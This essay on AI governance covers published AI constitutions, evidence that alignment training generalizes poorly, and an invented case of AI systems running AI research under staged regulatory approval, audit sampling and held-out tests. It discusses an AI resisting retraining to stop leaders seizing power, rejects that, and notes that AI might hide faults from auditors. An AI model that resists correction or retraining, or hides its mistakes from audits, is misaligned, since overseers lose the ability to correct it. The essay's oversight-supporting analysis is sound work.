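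In the January 2026 version of its AI constitution, Anthropic put not undermining human oversight ahead of the model's own ethical judgment, because training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing. It also listed a few things the model must never do, and it expected to revise the document. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

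Such training does not always carry over to situations the developers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. This is some evidence for teaching general principles and the reasons for them, though general wording leaves more to the model's interpretation, as general wording in law leaves more to judges. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly"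 and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Making an AI system's values permanent would therefore be risky, because the values might be wrong or the system might have learned a distorted version of good ones. In either case, people would later need to be able to correct the system.

In an AI system, as in a constitution, the best candidates for lasting protection are the values that keep other choices open. The system should accept correction and shutdown, and it should refuse to help anyone take power away from the public. Its approach to religion, family life and economic policy should stay open to change.

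These two protected values can conflict. Suppose a company's leaders order their AI to help them seize power, and decide to retrain it when it refuses. An AI that resisted retraining might save a democracy, but if its judgment were mistaken, nobody could correct it. As long as people cannot reliably check an AI's judgment, the safer rule is that it may refuse to help but may not resist being stopped or retrained. Other people then have to guard against the leaders, for example through a rule that no single person or office can order retraining.

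Each developer now decides when to change its own document. That is acceptable for most provisions if the company publishes the change and its reasons in advance. For the few protected values, an outside body should have to approve a change twice, several months apart, much as Sweden's parliament did with constitutional amendments. Stopping a faulty model should never have to wait for this procedure. The outside body should be able to reject changes but not write its own, because a government could otherwise use that body to put its politics into every system. Having different documents for different developers also helps keep one mistake from spreading to every system.

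### An illustration: letting AI run AI research

In this invented example, a developer has 1,000 researchers, and AI already does about half of the research. The leaders propose letting AI systems choose and run most experiments and train the next model, while people read summaries.

The board starts by asking how the company could return to doing research without AI. In the first month, it could switch the systems off and the researchers would resume their work. After two years, many of them would have left, and perhaps nobody would understand the methods in use. Because the change becomes irreversible gradually, a team tries every three months to reproduce a recent result without AI, and the board treats repeated failure as a warning.

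It then considers whether a company should wait. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 3% chance of an irreversible failure, and that six months of testing would reduce this to 2% but cost the company $20 billion. If a failure would destroy the company's entire value of $1 trillion, the reduction in risk is worth only $10 billion to its owners, so they would go ahead. But if the failure would also do $50 trillion of harm to everyone else, the reduction is worth $510 billion overall. Waiting is then the better choice unless the delay would cost other people more than $490 billion, for instance by postponing cures.

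The company should therefore not decide alone. A national regulator must approve the plan and publish its reasons, and the government should inform other countries, since a failure could harm them too. A commissioner for future generations should ask how people could reverse the work in 20 years and who would pay, and a named director should answer in public. Because neither the regulator nor the commissioner can consent for people in other countries or people not yet born, the regulator should approve only stages that people can still reverse.

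In the first stage, AI systems run one isolated project on models too small to be dangerous, and the company uses none of the results in its main model. This may reveal ordinary faults but not those that appear only in more capable systems. In the second stage, AI may run up to 70% of the research for six months. The permission then lapses unless the company has met these conditions:

- people can explain a random sample of the systems' decisions
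- the company has shown that it can return to an earlier model within a day and carry on with human researchers for two weeks
- outside evaluators have the same access as employees and can publish their conclusions without the company's approval
- no new model has worked on research until at least 60 days after its training.

A small random sample can easily miss rare faults. Suppose AI systems make 100,000 research decisions a month and ten of them contain a serious hidden fault. If people check a random 1%, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one fault in a month and a 45% chance in six months. To raise the six-month chance to 95%, they would have to check about 5% of the decisions, or 5,000 a month. These figures assume that people recognise every fault they see, which is doubtful if the AI is hiding its mistakes.

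The systems might also propose the training data and tests for their successor. The regulator allows this but requires people to approve any change to the successor's values. People keep a separate set of tests that the systems cannot see or edit. Otherwise, a fault in one generation could affect how the company judges the next.

The leaders later ask to let the systems build each new generation without people following the work. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company. The regulator refuses, because people need to follow the research to check whether the other conditions still hold.

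Then a foreign rival goes ahead, and the company asks for an exemption. Such pressure is realistic. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by AI company employees, warns that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that society may need "the option to buy time". If the regulator grants the exemption, the rival can use it to justify its own haste, but if the regulator refuses, a less careful developer may reach superintelligence first. The regulator could renew the second stage, which keeps much of the speed, while the government seeks the same limits abroad. This works only if the rival's government agrees before the rival gains a decisive lead.
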